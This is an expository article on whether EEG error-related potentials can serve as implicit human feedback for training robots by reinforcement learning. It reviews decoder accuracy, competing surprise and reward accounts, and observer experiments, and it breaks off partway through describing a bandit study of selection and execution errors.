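# Do brain responses to an agent's errors show what its user wants? Implicit neural feedback in reinforcement learning

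## Brain responses to error and how an agent can learn from them

An error-related potential (ErrP) is a brief change in voltage on the scalp, strongest over the front midline of the head, that appears after a person makes or sees an error. Researchers record it with electroencephalography (EEG), which measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Since about 2010, a few laboratories have used these responses to train robots and software agents. A person watches the machine, and the machine learns to avoid whatever triggers the response.

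In a simple case, a person wearing an EEG cap watches a robot arm reach across a table and pass close to a wine glass. A program reads the EEG and estimates a 0.8 probability that the person has just perceived an error. The robot's reward, the number it is trained to maximize, then falls from 0.9 to 0.2. Batzianoulis, Iwane and colleagues (2021), in *Customizing skills for assistive robotic manipulators*, ran a real arm past a wine glass while a program read the participants' EEG. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, computed the reward in a similar task as one minus the probability of an error-related potential (ErrP) and described the approach as "human-aligned".

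The robot has recorded the person's reaction only as a lower number, which contains no information about the glass. The person may have feared for the glass, may not have expected the arm to move that way, or may have noticed the arm breaking a rule that an experimenter explained ten minutes earlier. Whether this kind of training brings a robot closer to what its user wants depends on which of these the brain response reflects.

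### Learning from reward and from people

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A program, called the agent, observes its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward over time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with a thermostat that can switch a heater on or off. It receives a reward of 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first it switches the heater at random, but after many attempts it learns to heat the room when the room is cold. Somebody chose the range around 70°F to represent comfort, so if the occupants prefer 65°F, the thermostat will still learn to keep the room near 70°F.

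A reward is much harder to write down for a robot that should move considerately around someone's belongings than for a thermostat. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human judgements supply or shape the reward instead. In early versions, people scored an agent's actions as it went along. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues had people choose between clips of an agent playing Atari games, and trained a model on those choices to produce the reward. The method became widely known through ChatGPT. Lambert calls the resulting reward at best a proxy, a measurable quantity that developers optimise in place of what they want.

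Scores and choices are explicit feedback, because people give them to instruct the agent. Implicit feedback comes from reactions that people did not produce for that purpose, such as a grimace, a glance or an ErrP. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) lists brain error potentials as a kind of unintentional feedback. In its framework, the position of a slider can serve as the reward more or less directly, whereas an implicit reaction needs a statistical model to interpret it. For an ErrP, the model has to infer both a value (how good or bad the behaviour was) and a target (which piece of behaviour the value belongs to), because the signal does not state either one.

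### The response and the decoder

Neuroscientists first described the brain's response to errors in the early 1990s, in volunteers who pressed the wrong key during fast choice tasks. Within 50 to 100 milliseconds of the mistake, the voltage over the front midline of the head dipped, and a positive swing followed further back. A similar dip, the feedback-related negativity (FRN), comes 200 to 300 milliseconds after feedback about an outcome and is usually larger when the outcome is bad or unexpected. People also show such responses when they watch another person or a machine make a mistake, and most robot training with brain signals relies on these. In *Errare machinale est*, a review of the first decade of engineering work, Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán (2014) describe the typical response to a machine's mistake as a positive peak at about 200 milliseconds, a larger negative one at about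 250 and a larger positive one at about 320. The response probably originates in the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes.

Researchers get those timings by averaging the EEG over many errors and over many correct actions, then taking the difference between the two averages. The resulting waveform still varies. Xavier Fidêncio, Klaes and Iossifidis (2022), in *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces*, compared seven types of ErrP across the literature and could not settle on a standard waveform for any of them. People watching a cursor showed peaks at 200, 260 and 330 milliseconds, while people watching a robot showed a positive peak at 300 milliseconds and a negative one at 400.

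Averaging a hundred trials cuts unrelated noise roughly tenfold, but a robot that has just steered around a glass has only one trial to use. In a single trial, unrelated brain activity and voltages from eye movements obscure the response. A decoder is a classifier that uses a stretch of EEG to estimate the probability that the person perceived an error. Most decoders use the voltage at a few front-midline electrodes between about 200 and 600 milliseconds after the event. Chavarriaga and colleagues put typical accuracy at about 80 per cent. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026) reviewed thirteen studies, all from laboratories, and found average accuracies between 54 and 87.2 per cent, with the lower figure coming from a test on two people.

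A decoder with 80 per cent accuracy can still raise many false alarms. If a robot errs in 20 of 100 movements and the decoder correctly classifies 80 per cent of both errors and correct movements, it will flag 16 of the 20 errors but also 16 of the 80 correct movements, so half of its alarms will be false. In *Error-related potentials*, Pires, Castelo-Branco and colleagues (2022) list poor single-trial accuracy among the field's open problems, along with the need for calibration and the weak transfer of decoders between people and tasks.

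### Where the idea came from

Engineers first wanted to use the ErrP to correct mistakes. A brain-computer interface, which turns brain activity into commands for a device, often misreads that activity. In 2000, Schalk and colleagues studied four people steering a cursor by EEG and showed that the interface's mistakes triggered their own error response. In 2003, Parra and colleagues used such responses to reverse people's wrong key presses. Ferrez and Millán later moved a cursor back a step whenever they detected an ErrP, which cut the error rate from about 30 per cent to less than 9 per cent in a test on two people.

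Undoing a mistake leaves the machine just as likely to repeat it, so researchers next treated a detected ErrP as a negative reward for the action that came before it. Chavarriaga and Millán tried this in 2010 on recordings from six people who had watched a moving cursor, and the program learned to move towards the target. In the same year, Iturrate and colleagues did it in real time with two people, each of whom picked a destination and then watched a simulated robot. According to Chavarriaga and colleagues, the policy converged towards the best route to the chosen destination in 92 per cent of cases for one person and 75 per cent for the other.

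Neural feedback is attractive partly because it demands less effort from the user. Kim and colleagues object that button presses and preference labels interrupt the interaction and burden the user, whereas EEG can be recorded throughout. Kim, Kirchner and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*, call constant explicit feedback "very demanding and tiresome", and *Evaluating robotic actions* raises the same concern about surgeons, who have little time to label a training robot's every move. Other users cannot speak or press a button at all, and Batzianoulis and colleagues intend their work for people with severe motor disabilities. *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026) pursues hands-free, speech-free feedback with functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which uses light to track slow changes in blood oxygen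 in the outer brain.

Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues add a more ambitious reason: an ErrP may be available even where nobody can write a reward function, or where the right behaviour differs from person to person. This is an advantage only if the response reflects the person's own standard of right behaviour.

### From event to policy

There are six steps between the arm's close pass and a change in its policy, and information can be lost at each one. The person perceives the event and compares it with something, and their brain responds. The decoder then estimates the probability of an error, the estimate becomes a reward, and the reward changes the policy.

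Perception fails most simply when the person is not paying attention. Achanccaray and colleagues describe an experiment in which harder mental arithmetic reduced the brain's response to a robot arm's unexpected stops, and another in which some participants grew bored and reacted less to a robot's wrong turns. A person can also misjudge what they see. From a low chair, an agent's safe path may look like a collision course, and the person's brain will then respond to an error the agent didn't make.

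The user may be comparing the arm's path with the path she predicted, the instructions she received, or what she wants for the glass. Nobody can observe this comparison, and neuroscientists have competing theories of what the brain computes at this point. The decoder receives the voltage but not the standard she used.

The brain's response then varies for reasons unrelated to how bad the pass was. Chavarriaga and colleagues note that people tend to show smaller ErrPs when they monitor a device than when they control it. Timing is also a problem. *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026) objects that an ErrP comes only after the error, which may delay the correction. A smoothly moving arm also has no obvious moment when it starts to go wrong. In a study by Batzianoulis and colleagues, live decoding was 83 per cent accurate on stretches of EEG aligned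 to a known moment and 70 per cent accurate when the decoder ran continuously.

A decoder learns from labelled examples. Usually the experimenter labels them by rule, marking each trial according to whether the robot erred. The decoder then estimates how likely a new stretch of EEG is to belong to the error class. If the user's idea of an error differs from the experimenter's, the decoder can predict the experimenter's labels with high accuracy and still misidentify what the user considers an error.

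Designers must then choose how to turn the estimate into a reward. In the experiments that Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues tabulate, a detected error gives a reward of −1, −0.25 or 0, and the absence of one usually gives +1. A probability of 0.8 that an error response occurred indicates little about how much the error mattered, so a robot may receive the same penalty for brushing against an heirloom as for making a slightly clumsy turn. Most of these schemes also treat the absence of a detected error as approval, even if the user was looking out of the window.

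Many different policies can then raise the same reward: the arm might keep farther from the glass, slow down, take another route, or stop reaching for things. Kim and colleagues' 2025 system guards against the last of these by combining the neural reward with signals for success and for collisions. Random decoding mistakes are less of a worry because they average out over many trials. Chavarriaga and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning can still converge on the best policy with noisy rewards, as long as the estimates are better than chance. But if the decoder reliably detects surprise where its designers hoped for disapproval, the error doesn't average out, and further training fits the policy more closely to surprise.

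### Four things a response could mark

A correctly decoded ErrP could therefore indicate an unexpected event, failure at an assigned goal, failure at the user's own goal, or conflict with a considered preference. In the glass example these usually occur together, but a small change in the situation could produce one without the others.

A user can be startled by an action without objecting to it. This could happen if the arm has always passed to the left of the glass and today passes to the right, with more room to spare.

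An assigned goal is one that an experimenter gives to the participant. Suppose the instructions count any pass within ten centimetres of the glass as an error, and the arm passes at eight, as it has all afternoon. The glass belongs to the laboratory and the participant does not mind what happens to it, so the arm has failed only by the experimenter's standard.

The user's own goal is what she wants the agent to achieve in the current task. Suppose the glass in her home was her grandmother's, and she wants the robot's arm to stay well away from it. The arm has passed close to the glass every morning this week, so she expects it to happen again, and it does. The movement doesn't surprise her, and there is no instruction for it to violate, but it still isn't what she wants. Such goals differ between people. In the experiments of Batzianoulis and colleagues, the learned paths ran nearer to the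 glass for some participants than for others.

A considered preference is what a person would choose or endorse after reflection, knowing the relevant facts. Suppose the user learns that the arm reliably stops before contact and that the long way round doubles the wait for her drink. On reflection she prefers the close pass, though she still winces at it. There may also be no error response when the arm acts against a considered preference. For example, it might smoothly bring her a third glass of wine, which she has just asked for, on an evening when she had resolved to stop at one and would still endorse that resolution the next morning.

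What a robot would learn depends on what the brain response marks. If it marks surprise, training makes the robot predictable, but the robot could still graze the heirloom at the same spot every day. If it marks failure at an assigned goal, the robot learns to follow the ten-centimetre rule even in kitchens where nobody asked for it. If it marks failure at the user's own goal, the robot learns to do the task her way, which would already be valuable. To be aligned with her values in any strong sense, the robot has to learn her considered preference.

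Standard experiments do little to separate these possible causes. In most of the studies that Achanccaray and colleagues reviewed, researchers made the robot err at random in 20 to 35 per cent of trials. Such an error is rarer than a correct action, breaks the assigned task, and presumably thwarts what cooperative participants want for the moment, so a decoder can perform well on it whichever of these drives the response. Chavarriaga and colleagues report that ErrPs became smaller but did not disappear when machines erred in 40 or 50 per cent of moves, so rarity alone cannot explain them. However, participants in those tests were still judging the machine against a target that the experimenters had set.

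## Laboratory tests of whether the response marks a missed goal or a surprise

Psychologists have argued since the early 2000s over whether the brain's response to an error marks failure or surprise. Most of their experiments use small gambles, because the experimenter can then set how good an outcome is separately from how likely it is. In a smaller number, people watch someone else act, which is closer to the position of a robot's user.

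### The signed and unsigned accounts

In 2002 Clay Holroyd and Michael Coles proposed that the response belongs to the brain's system for learning from reward. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, continually forecast how well things will go. Dopamine cells in the midbrain briefly become more active when events turn out better than forecast, and less active when events turn out worse. According to the theory, the drop in dopamine frees cells in the anterior cingulate cortex from inhibition, and their activity produces the negative voltage on the scalp. San Martín (2012), in *Event-related potential studies of outcome processing and feedback-guided learning*, explains that the dopamine signal also corrects the forecast and changes which actions the person will favour next time.

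The theory rests on a signed prediction error:

δ = r − V

Here r is the value of the outcome and V is the value the person expected, averaged over all possible outcomes. A negative δ means the outcome was worse than expected. The more negative δ is, the larger the feedback-related negativity (FRN) should be.

William Alexander and Joshua Brown's predicted response-outcome model, published in 2011, drops the distinction between better and worse. In their model the medial frontal cortex, which includes the anterior cingulate, predicts what will follow an action and becomes active when something else happens, welcome or not. In its simplest form this is an unsigned prediction error:

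|δ| = |r − V|

The full model tracks particular outcomes rather than their value, and it gives special weight to predicted outcomes that do not occur.

Suppose a person can win or lose 10 yuan, and each outcome below had only a 30 per cent chance of happening.

| Unexpected outcome | Expected value (V) | Signed error | Unsigned error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A win | 3 | +7 | 7 |
| A missed win | 7 | −7 | 7 |
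| A loss | −3 | −7 | 7 |
| An escape from a loss | −7 | +7 | 7 |

The signed account predicts a large FRN only after the missed win and the loss, while the unsigned account predicts an equally large FRN in all four rows. Their predictions differ only for pleasant surprises, and the usual experiment with a robot that occasionally errs contains hardly any of these.

### Money, losses and electric shocks

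Talmi, Atkinson and El-Deredy (2013), in *The Feedback-Related Negativity Signals Salience Prediction Errors, Not Reward Prediction Errors*, tested participants in one session where they could receive money and another where they could receive a painful shock. The voltage was more negative when an expected reward didn't come than when an unexpected one did, as the signed account predicts. But it was also more negative when an expected shock didn't come than when an unexpected one did. The signed account predicts the reverse for shocks, because avoiding one is better than expected. The researchers concluded that the FRN reflects salience, meaning how much an event stands out, rather than value.

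Money and shocks also differ in timing. Rawls, Miskovic and colleagues (2020) point out in *Feedback-Related Negativity and Frontal Midline Theta Reflect Dissociable Processing of Reinforcement* that a shock hurts immediately, whereas participants collect their winnings after the experiment. Huang and Yu (2014), in *The feedback-related negativity reflects "more or less" prediction error*, avoided the problem by using only money. Their fifteen participants first saw a pie chart showing the true chances of the coming outcome, which were 30 or 70 per cent. In half of the 600 trials, they could win 10 to 39 yuan or nothing. In the other half, they could lose 10 to 39 yuan or nothing.

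Huang and Yu measured the average voltage at a front-midline electrode between 200 and 320 milliseconds after the outcome. A lower voltage means a larger FRN. The voltage was 0.32 microvolts when a possible win or loss did not happen and 2.07 when it did. It was 2.42 microvolts lower after escaping a loss than after losing, but only 1.08 lower after missing a win than after winning. Presumably all fifteen people preferred keeping their money to losing it, so the larger FRN after an escaped loss was not a sign of dislike.

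Huang and Yu suggest that the response sorts outcomes into "more" and "less" than expected. In the table above, the missed win and the escaped loss would both count as seven less than expected. This explains only part of their data, because infrequent outcomes of every kind also gave a more negative voltage than frequent ones (0.57 against 1.82 microvolts), even the infrequent wins and losses, which are more than expected. Felt surprise cannot explain the rest, because participants did not report reliably more surprise when an outcome failed to happen than when it happened. Two effects seem to add together, one from an outcome being rare and one from an expected event not happening. The experiment had only fifteen participants and two levels of probability, so it cannot show how either effect grows.

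If the same pattern held for watched movements, a robot could lose reward for doing well. For example, a user who expects the arm to hit the glass might show the response when the arm avoids it.

In *Neural Activities Underlying the Feedback Express Salience Prediction Errors*, Gu, Hu and colleagues (2016) looked for the source of these signals using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen throughout the brain. After a cue signalled a 25 or 75 per cent chance of money or of a shock, participants pressed a button to say whether they expected it. Activity rose with the prediction error for both money and shocks in the fusiform gyrus (which processes visual information), the right middle frontal gyrus and part of the cingulate gyrus. No area showed the pattern that the signed account predicts.

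This supports the unsigned account of the FRN less than it first appears to. The anterior cingulate, the probable source of the FRN, showed no unsigned signal. It was more active after expected outcomes than after unexpected ones, the opposite of what Alexander and Brown's model predicts. Blood oxygen changes over seconds, so a scan also cannot isolate activity in the tenth of a second when the FRN appears.

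### Evidence that good and bad outcomes still differ

San Martín calls the larger FRN after bad outcomes the most consistent finding in the research on it. *Valence and magnitude ambiguity in feedback processing* (2017) reports an average voltage of 5.15 microvolts after good feedback and 3.22 after bad feedback. The effect was large by the standards of this research, with a partial eta squared of 0.25, meaning the type of feedback accounted for about a quarter of the variation left after other factors. Feedback that left participants unsure whether they had done well produced 2.88 microvolts, which was not statistically different from the voltage after bad feedback. A user who cannot tell whether a robot's move was a mistake might therefore produce much the same signal as one who disapproves of it.

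In *Brain potentials associated with expected and unexpected good and bad outcomes* (2005), Hajcak, Holroyd and colleagues tested how much expectation adds to this difference. Seventeen students guessed which of four doors hid a prize, after a cue told them whether one, two or three of the doors had prizes. Wrong guesses produced the response, which was equally large whether the student had good or poor odds. Another response, the P300, a positive wave largest towards the back of the head, grew with unexpectedness, equally for good and bad outcomes. The pattern was the same in a second experiment, where they varied how often bad outcomes occurred.

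The result counts against the signed account, which predicts the largest FRN when bad news is least expected. It is much weaker evidence about the unsigned account, because the researchers subtracted the voltage after good news from the voltage after equally unexpected bad news, which removes anything that surprise adds to both. Huang and Yu used the raw voltage, which keeps this effect of surprise. Two laboratories can therefore reach opposite conclusions about surprise from similar brain activity.

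The measure doesn't explain every disagreement. Hajcak and colleagues describe a 2004 experiment by Holroyd, Larsen and Cohen in which winning nothing produced a large response in a game where people could win money, but the same feedback produced none in a game where they could lose it. Huang and Yu found a strong response to that feedback when people could lose money. In 2016 Heydari and Holroyd repeated the comparison of money and shocks in a virtual maze, and the response depended on whether the outcome was good or bad.

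Single experiments point in both directions, so a meta-analysis carries more weight. Sambrook and Goslin, in *A neural reward prediction error revealed by a meta-analysis of ERPs* (2015), combined 55 datasets, eight of them unpublished. Published effect sizes were hard to compare because laboratories had measured the FRN differently, sometimes in time windows that did not overlap. Sambrook and Goslin therefore digitised the published waveforms point by point, averaged them and measured the result in one standard way. The gap between responses to bad and good outcomes widened as the prediction error grew, as a signed error requires, both in the 26 datasets that varied how likely a reward was and in the 29 that varied its size. The size of the prediction error also affected much of the waveform regardless of whether the outcome was good or bad, which is characteristic of an unsigned error.

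This is the best evidence for a signed component, but it has two gaps. Only two of the studies included trials in which people could lose but not win, so the pooled data provide little evidence about escaped losses. When people can win but not lose, a missed win is both the worse outcome and the absence of an anticipated event, so the two explanations predict the same response. Sambrook and Goslin also excluded every experiment in which people watched somebody else perform.

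Even the signed component may be two overlapping responses. *Single-trial modeling separates multiple overlapping prediction errors during reward processing* (Hoy and colleagues, 2021) modelled EEG from an interval-timing task trial by trial instead of comparing averages. At a frontal electrode, larger prediction errors lowered the voltage after bad outcomes and raised it after good ones, as a signed signal would. Separate analyses of wins and losses found one response at the front of the head that grew with the size of the error after losses, and another further back that grew with it after wins. These two unsigned responses looked like a signed one when combined. *Separate neural representations of prediction error valence and surprise* (Fouragnan, Retzler and Philiastides, 2018), a meta-analysis of fMRI studies, reached a compatible conclusion.

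The distinction matters less for engineering than for the theory, since a decoder could still tell good outcomes from bad by which of the two responses is present. A more serious limitation is that Holroyd and Coles's theory does not specify what makes an outcome bad. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues found in 2004 that when feedback showed both how much money a person had won and whether the choice had been correct, the FRN followed whichever the display emphasised. A signed response would therefore show that an outcome was bad by the standard the person was using at that moment, which the experimenter may have supplied.

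### Watching someone else make the mistake

Watching an error usually produces a smaller and later brain response than making one. *Effects of trait empathy and expectation on the processing of observed actions* (Albrecht and Bellebaum, 2020) tested what drives the observer's response with a shell game, in which a player must track a ball under one of two moving shells. In the study, 33 people watched a fictitious player called Daniel, who chose wrongly in exactly half of the trials. The observers could see the ball throughout.

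In two of the four blocks, the ball secretly switched shells. The researchers told the observers that Daniel could almost never see the switch, so the observers should have expected him to pick the empty shell. In an earlier version of the game, Kobza and Bellebaum had found a larger negative response when a tricked player chose correctly than when he chose wrongly. This looks like a response to surprise, but the observers may instead have been registering the player's error on his behalf. A tricked player believes the ball is under the other shell, so pointing to the correct one is a slip from his point of view.

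To separate these explanations, Albrecht and Bellebaum made the shells move more than three times as fast in half of the trials and told the observers that Daniel would have to guess more often. This should weaken the observers' expectations without changing which choice is right or wrong from anyone's point of view. The researchers occasionally paused the game to ask the observers where Daniel would point. Observers expected a correct choice less often when Daniel had been tricked than when he had not, by about 35 percentage points in slow trials and about 15 in fast trials.

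A negative response at about 160 milliseconds was larger for choices that observers had expected less, but expectation accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation (a partial eta squared of 0.02). A later negative response, at about 335 milliseconds, did not follow expectations. It was larger after wrong choices than after correct ones when the shells moved fast (a partial eta squared of 0.06), but did not differ reliably when they moved slowly.

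Albrecht and Bellebaum concluded that expectation mainly drives the response to an observed action, but the support for this is thin. They had predicted the effect in the later response and turned to the earlier one after inspecting the waveforms. In the fast trials without the trick, the early response was larger after correct choices, even though observers expected correct choices more often in those trials than after a trick. The later response also falls in the window that most decoders use, and when it varied in this experiment, it varied with whether Daniel was right.

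*Modulators of the Processing of Own and Observed Actions* (Albrecht, 2022) strengthens their case with a second study using the same game, in which observers' expectations on individual trials did predict a later response. Observers' empathy affected their expectations but did not otherwise help explain the response, which makes it less likely that they were registering errors on the player's behalf.

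*Error, rather than its probability, elicits specific electrocortical signatures* (Pezzetta, Nicolardi and Tidoni, 2018) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Twenty-five young adults in a virtual-reality room saw an avatar's arm from a first-person perspective, as if it were their own, reach for a glass and sometimes miss. *Embodying Others in Immersive Virtual Reality* (Pavone, Tieri and colleagues, 2016) had found error responses in a similar setting, but with errors rarer than correct reaches. The 2018 experiment made errors more common than correct reaches. *EEG indices of performance monitoring activity and error predictability* (Pezzetta, Nicolardi and Tidoni, 2017), a conference report on 20 participants, had already used 70 per cent errors and 30 per cent correct reaches.

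In the 2018 experiment, the usual signs of error processing still appeared after misses, even though correct reaches were rarer. The alpha rhythm, an oscillation of roughly ten cycles a second that weakens when something new catches a person's attention, weakened more after correct reaches. This is evidence that the reversed ratio made success the novel event for participants.

| | Albrecht and Bellebaum | Pezzetta and colleagues (2018) |
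|---|---|---|
| Observers | 33 | 25 |
| What they watched | A player pointing to one of two shells | An avatar's arm reaching for a glass, seen as if their own |
| Share of errors | Half | More than half |
| How expectation varied | Observers learned whether the player had missed a switch and whether he would often have to guess | Misses were more common than successful reaches |
| Measures | Voltage dips at about 160 and 335 ms | Voltage responses, theta and alpha rhythms |
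| Main finding | Early dip follows expectation; late dip follows correctness in hard trials | Error signs persist although errors are common |

The two experiments' findings are more compatible than their conclusions. Both show that an error response does not require errors to be rare. Pezzetta and colleagues changed how often errors occurred, whereas Albrecht and Bellebaum changed what observers believed about a particular choice. What an observer expects on a given trial can differ from the overall error rate. Someone who has watched an arm miss seven times out of ten may still predict, as the hand nears the glass, that it will succeed this time. A miss is then unexpected even though misses are common. Pezzetta and colleagues' result therefore rules out rarity as the full explanation, but the response could still depend on what the observer expects of each movement.

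Researchers still disagree about whether an error adds anything to the brain response when the observer fully expects it. Neither experiment settles this. Settling it would require comparing errors that observers predict just before they happen, as when a user sees that the arm is about to clip the glass again, with correct actions that they predict equally well.

The tasks may also have directed participants' attention to different things. Albrecht suggests that the medial frontal cortex signals a need to adapt either one's actions or one's predictions, depending on the task. Observers of the shell game knew that the researchers might ask what Daniel would do next, so they had a reason to attend to their predictions. People who see an arm as their own may care more about whether it reaches the glass. If this is right, a user curious about what a robot will do next and one who needs it to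 fetch a drink could respond differently to the same movement.

### Different signals in the same half-second

Researchers disagree partly because they use "error response" for several signals that occur close together in time. The FRN comes first, and the P300 and related positive waves follow between about 300 and 600 milliseconds. During much of the same period, the theta rhythm (four to eight cycles a second) grows stronger over the front midline. A decoder that uses the whole period receives a mixture of all three.

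Rawls and colleagues found that the FRN and theta respond to different things. They had 51 students press a button quickly when a target appeared. Depending on the cue, success earned points, prevented a loss of points or did not affect points. The researchers adjusted the time limit so that students succeeded in about two-thirds of trials. The FRN differed between failure and success only when points were at stake, and it varied with the number of points. Theta differed between failure and success in trials without points and in trials where students could earn points, but not in trials where they were trying to avoid a loss.

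Failures without points were presumably about as rare as the others, so the missing FRN suggests that an unexpected event produces an FRN only if it matters to the person. Theta looks more like a response to any unexpected event, although the exception for avoided losses does not fit that description. Decoders built on theta and on the FRN could therefore detect different errors when the same person watches the same robot.

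Medication can also separate the signals. *Combined EEG and immersive virtual reality unveil dopaminergic modulation of error monitoring* (Pezzetta, Ozkan and colleagues, 2023) tested people with Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine, while they watched an avatar's correct and incorrect actions. When the patients were off their medication, their theta response to errors changed, but a later positive wave and a slower rhythm still distinguished errors from correct actions. This suggests that the signals don't all come from one error detector, since they should then have changed together.

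A decoder that relies on the later positive waves deserves particular suspicion, because it is detecting how improbable an event was. In the experiment by Hajcak and colleagues, the P300 varied with how unexpected an outcome was but did not distinguish good outcomes from bad ones. The P300 is largest towards the back of the head, so a decoder that uses only front-midline electrodes may avoid most of it. However, Hoy and colleagues also found a late positive wave at the front of the head that varied with the probability of the outcome.

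### How a decoder can succeed by detecting rarity

A decoder learns whatever separates the trials labelled "error" from the rest. If errors are rare in the training session, a brain response to rare events separates them well, and nothing in the training procedure makes the decoder rely on a response to failure instead.

An extreme case is a decoder that detects only rarity, flagging 80 per cent of rare events and 20 per cent of common ones. If the robot errs in 20 movements out of 100, the decoder flags 16 of the 20 errors and correctly passes 64 of the 80 good movements. Its accuracy is 80 per cent, which is typical for the field. If the robot errs in 70 movements out of 100, as the avatar did in the 2017 report by Pezzetta and colleagues, good movements are the rare ones. The decoder then flags only 14 of the 70 errors and wrongly flags 24 of the 30 good movements, so its accuracy falls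 to 20 per cent. If half the movements are errors, neither kind is rare and the decoder performs at chance.

Researchers routinely test the decoder on fresh trials, but this will not reveal the problem if those trials come from a session with the same error rate. Balancing the training data by discarding correct trials does not help either. It stops the decoder from favouring the more common class, but the person wearing the cap still experienced errors as rare during the recording.

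Real decoders are unlikely to be this extreme. Chavarriaga and colleagues report that the response is smaller but still present at higher error rates, which suggests that part of the signal depends on rarity and part does not. Researchers could measure how much of a particular decoder's accuracy comes from each part by training the decoder where errors are rare and testing it where they are common.

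Some recent work varies the error rate. Farabbi and Mainardi (2024), in *Assessing the impact of stimulation environment and error probability*, designed an experiment to compare brain responses, attention and decoder performance when errors occur in 20 and in 50 per cent of trials. At 50 per cent, errors are no rarer than correct trials, but only a majority of errors would make the correct trials the rare ones. Other studies still keep errors rare. Gehrke, Terfurth and Gramann (2025), in *Moderating Role of Presence in EEG Responses to Visuo-haptic Prediction Error*, had 25 people grasp and place objects in virtual reality, where occasional disruptions served as errors. That design suits a study of how people notice glitches, but a decoder trained on such recordings could learn to detect rare events rather than missed goals.

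The error rate matters especially when an agent learns from the decoder. The agent may make mistakes in most of its moves at the start of a training run and in very few by the end. To the extent that the decoder relies on errors being rare, it will be least reliable at the start, when the agent has the most to learn.

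## Laboratory tests of whose goal counts and which errors register

In the shell game, observers watched a player succeed or fail at his own task. A robot's user usually has a stake in the outcome, and what she wants can differ from the robot succeeding at its task. If the robot plays chess against her, its best moves are bad news for her, so a decoder that detects her reaction to bad news would lower the robot's reward for playing well.

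### The performer's success or the observer's interest

*When decisions of others matter to me* (Marco-Pallarés, Krämer and colleagues, 2010) used a gambling task to separate the observer's interests from the performer's. Forty-eight pairs of strangers sat side by side while the researchers recorded EEG from both. One person, the performer, repeatedly bet 5 or 25 cents, and a second later the chosen number turned green for a win or red for a loss. The other, the observer, watched and counted particular outcomes, such as 25-cent losses. The pairs formed three groups of 16, which differed only in how the gamble affected the observer's pay.

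| Group | Observer's pay | Observer's voltage was more negative after | Time after the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | A fixed 3 euros | The performer's losses | 330–370 ms |
| Parallel | The same wins and losses as the performer | The performer's losses, but only of 25 cents | 260–300 ms |
| Reverse | A loss when the performer won, and a win when the performer lost | The performer's wins | 250–290 ms |

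The reverse group gives the clearest result. These observers saw the same display and did the same counting task as the others, but their response followed their own monetary outcomes. Neither the performer's success nor the counting task can explain that.

The other two groups are harder to interpret. Observers with a fixed payment still responded to a stranger's losses, so Marco-Pallarés and colleagues propose that two processes contribute to the response, one for the observer's own outcome and one for the other person's. If so, the parallel group should have shown the largest effect, because both people lost together, but it showed no reliable difference between wins and losses overall. The researchers also measured each group in the 40 milliseconds around the point where its responses to wins and losses differed most, which makes a chance finding more likely. This is a bigger concern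 for the neutral group, where the evidence was weaker than in the reverse group.

Other studies of errors that benefit the observer have produced conflicting results. In 2008 Itagaki and Katayama paired people with a fictitious gambler and found the FRN whenever the observer lost money, whatever happened to the gambler. Fukushima and Hiraki found in 2006 that men responded to their own losses in a competitive gamble, whereas women responded when their opponent lost, even though the women gained from it. The opponents knew each other, so the women may have been responding out of sympathy. However, Leng and Zhou later found equally large responses to a friend's losses and a stranger's.

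A further conflict comes from two 2009 fMRI studies in which other people's errors activated the observer's medial frontal cortex even when the observer profited from them. Marco-Pallarés and colleagues cite these studies but could not explain the discrepancy. It may arise because any spectator would consider a missed shot at goal a mistake, whereas a lost bet is bad luck. But EEG studies of real mistakes do not settle the matter, since Koban and colleagues found a response to another person's errors only when the two people were cooperating.

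In *The Social Situation Affects How We Process Feedback About Our Actions* (2019), Czeszumski, Ehinger and colleagues had both members of 26 pairs match striped patterns at the same time, one by the angle of the stripes and the other by their spacing. They recorded EEG from one member of each pair and set the difficulty so that each person would be right about half the time. In cooperative rounds, both people won 5 cents if both were right and lost 5 cents if both were wrong. In competitive rounds, a person who was right took 5 cents from a partner who was wrong. All other combinations left their money unchanged.

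Losses produced a voltage about 1.03 microvolts more negative than wins, and this difference was similar in cooperation and competition. Wins and losses were about equally common, so rarity cannot explain the difference. Regardless of the outcome, the voltage also differed by 1.54 microvolts between cooperative and competitive rounds, a larger gap than the one between wins and losses. A decoder calibrated while a user cooperates with a robot might therefore misclassify her responses when they compete, even if the difference between her responses to good and bad outcomes stays the same.

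Most household robots have no interests of their own, so what is good for the user will often also count as success for the robot. The two can differ when a robot serves several people. A robot that divides the last of the dinner fairly may give the person in the EEG cap less than she hoped for. The reverse group's results suggest that her brain response would count against the fair division.

### A wrong choice or a clumsy movement

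Suppose the user wants a glass of water. If the robot reaches for the wine, it has made a selection error and needs a different goal. If it reaches for the water and knocks it over, it has made an execution error and should keep the goal but improve its control of the arm. A robot that treats both errors as reasons to avoid the action it chose may learn to stop reaching for the water.

In *Distinct Neural Signatures of Outcome Monitoring After Selection and Execution Errors*, Mushtaq, McDougle and colleagues compared the two kinds of error in a three-armed bandit, a task in which people choose repeatedly among three options with different chances of reward. Twenty-nine people slid a pen across a tablet to shoot a hidden cursor through one of three circles. The circle turned green for a reward, red if the shot was accurate but earned no reward (a selection error), and yellow if the shot missed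 (an execution error).

All three circles gave a reward on 40 per cent of trials. One circle produced misses on 50 per cent of trials and selection errors on 10 per cent. The second reversed those rates, and the third produced each type of error on 30 per cent of trials. To achieve these rates, the researchers secretly moved the displayed cursor on almost half the trials. In a survey afterwards, participants generally agreed that their own poor reaches caused the misses.

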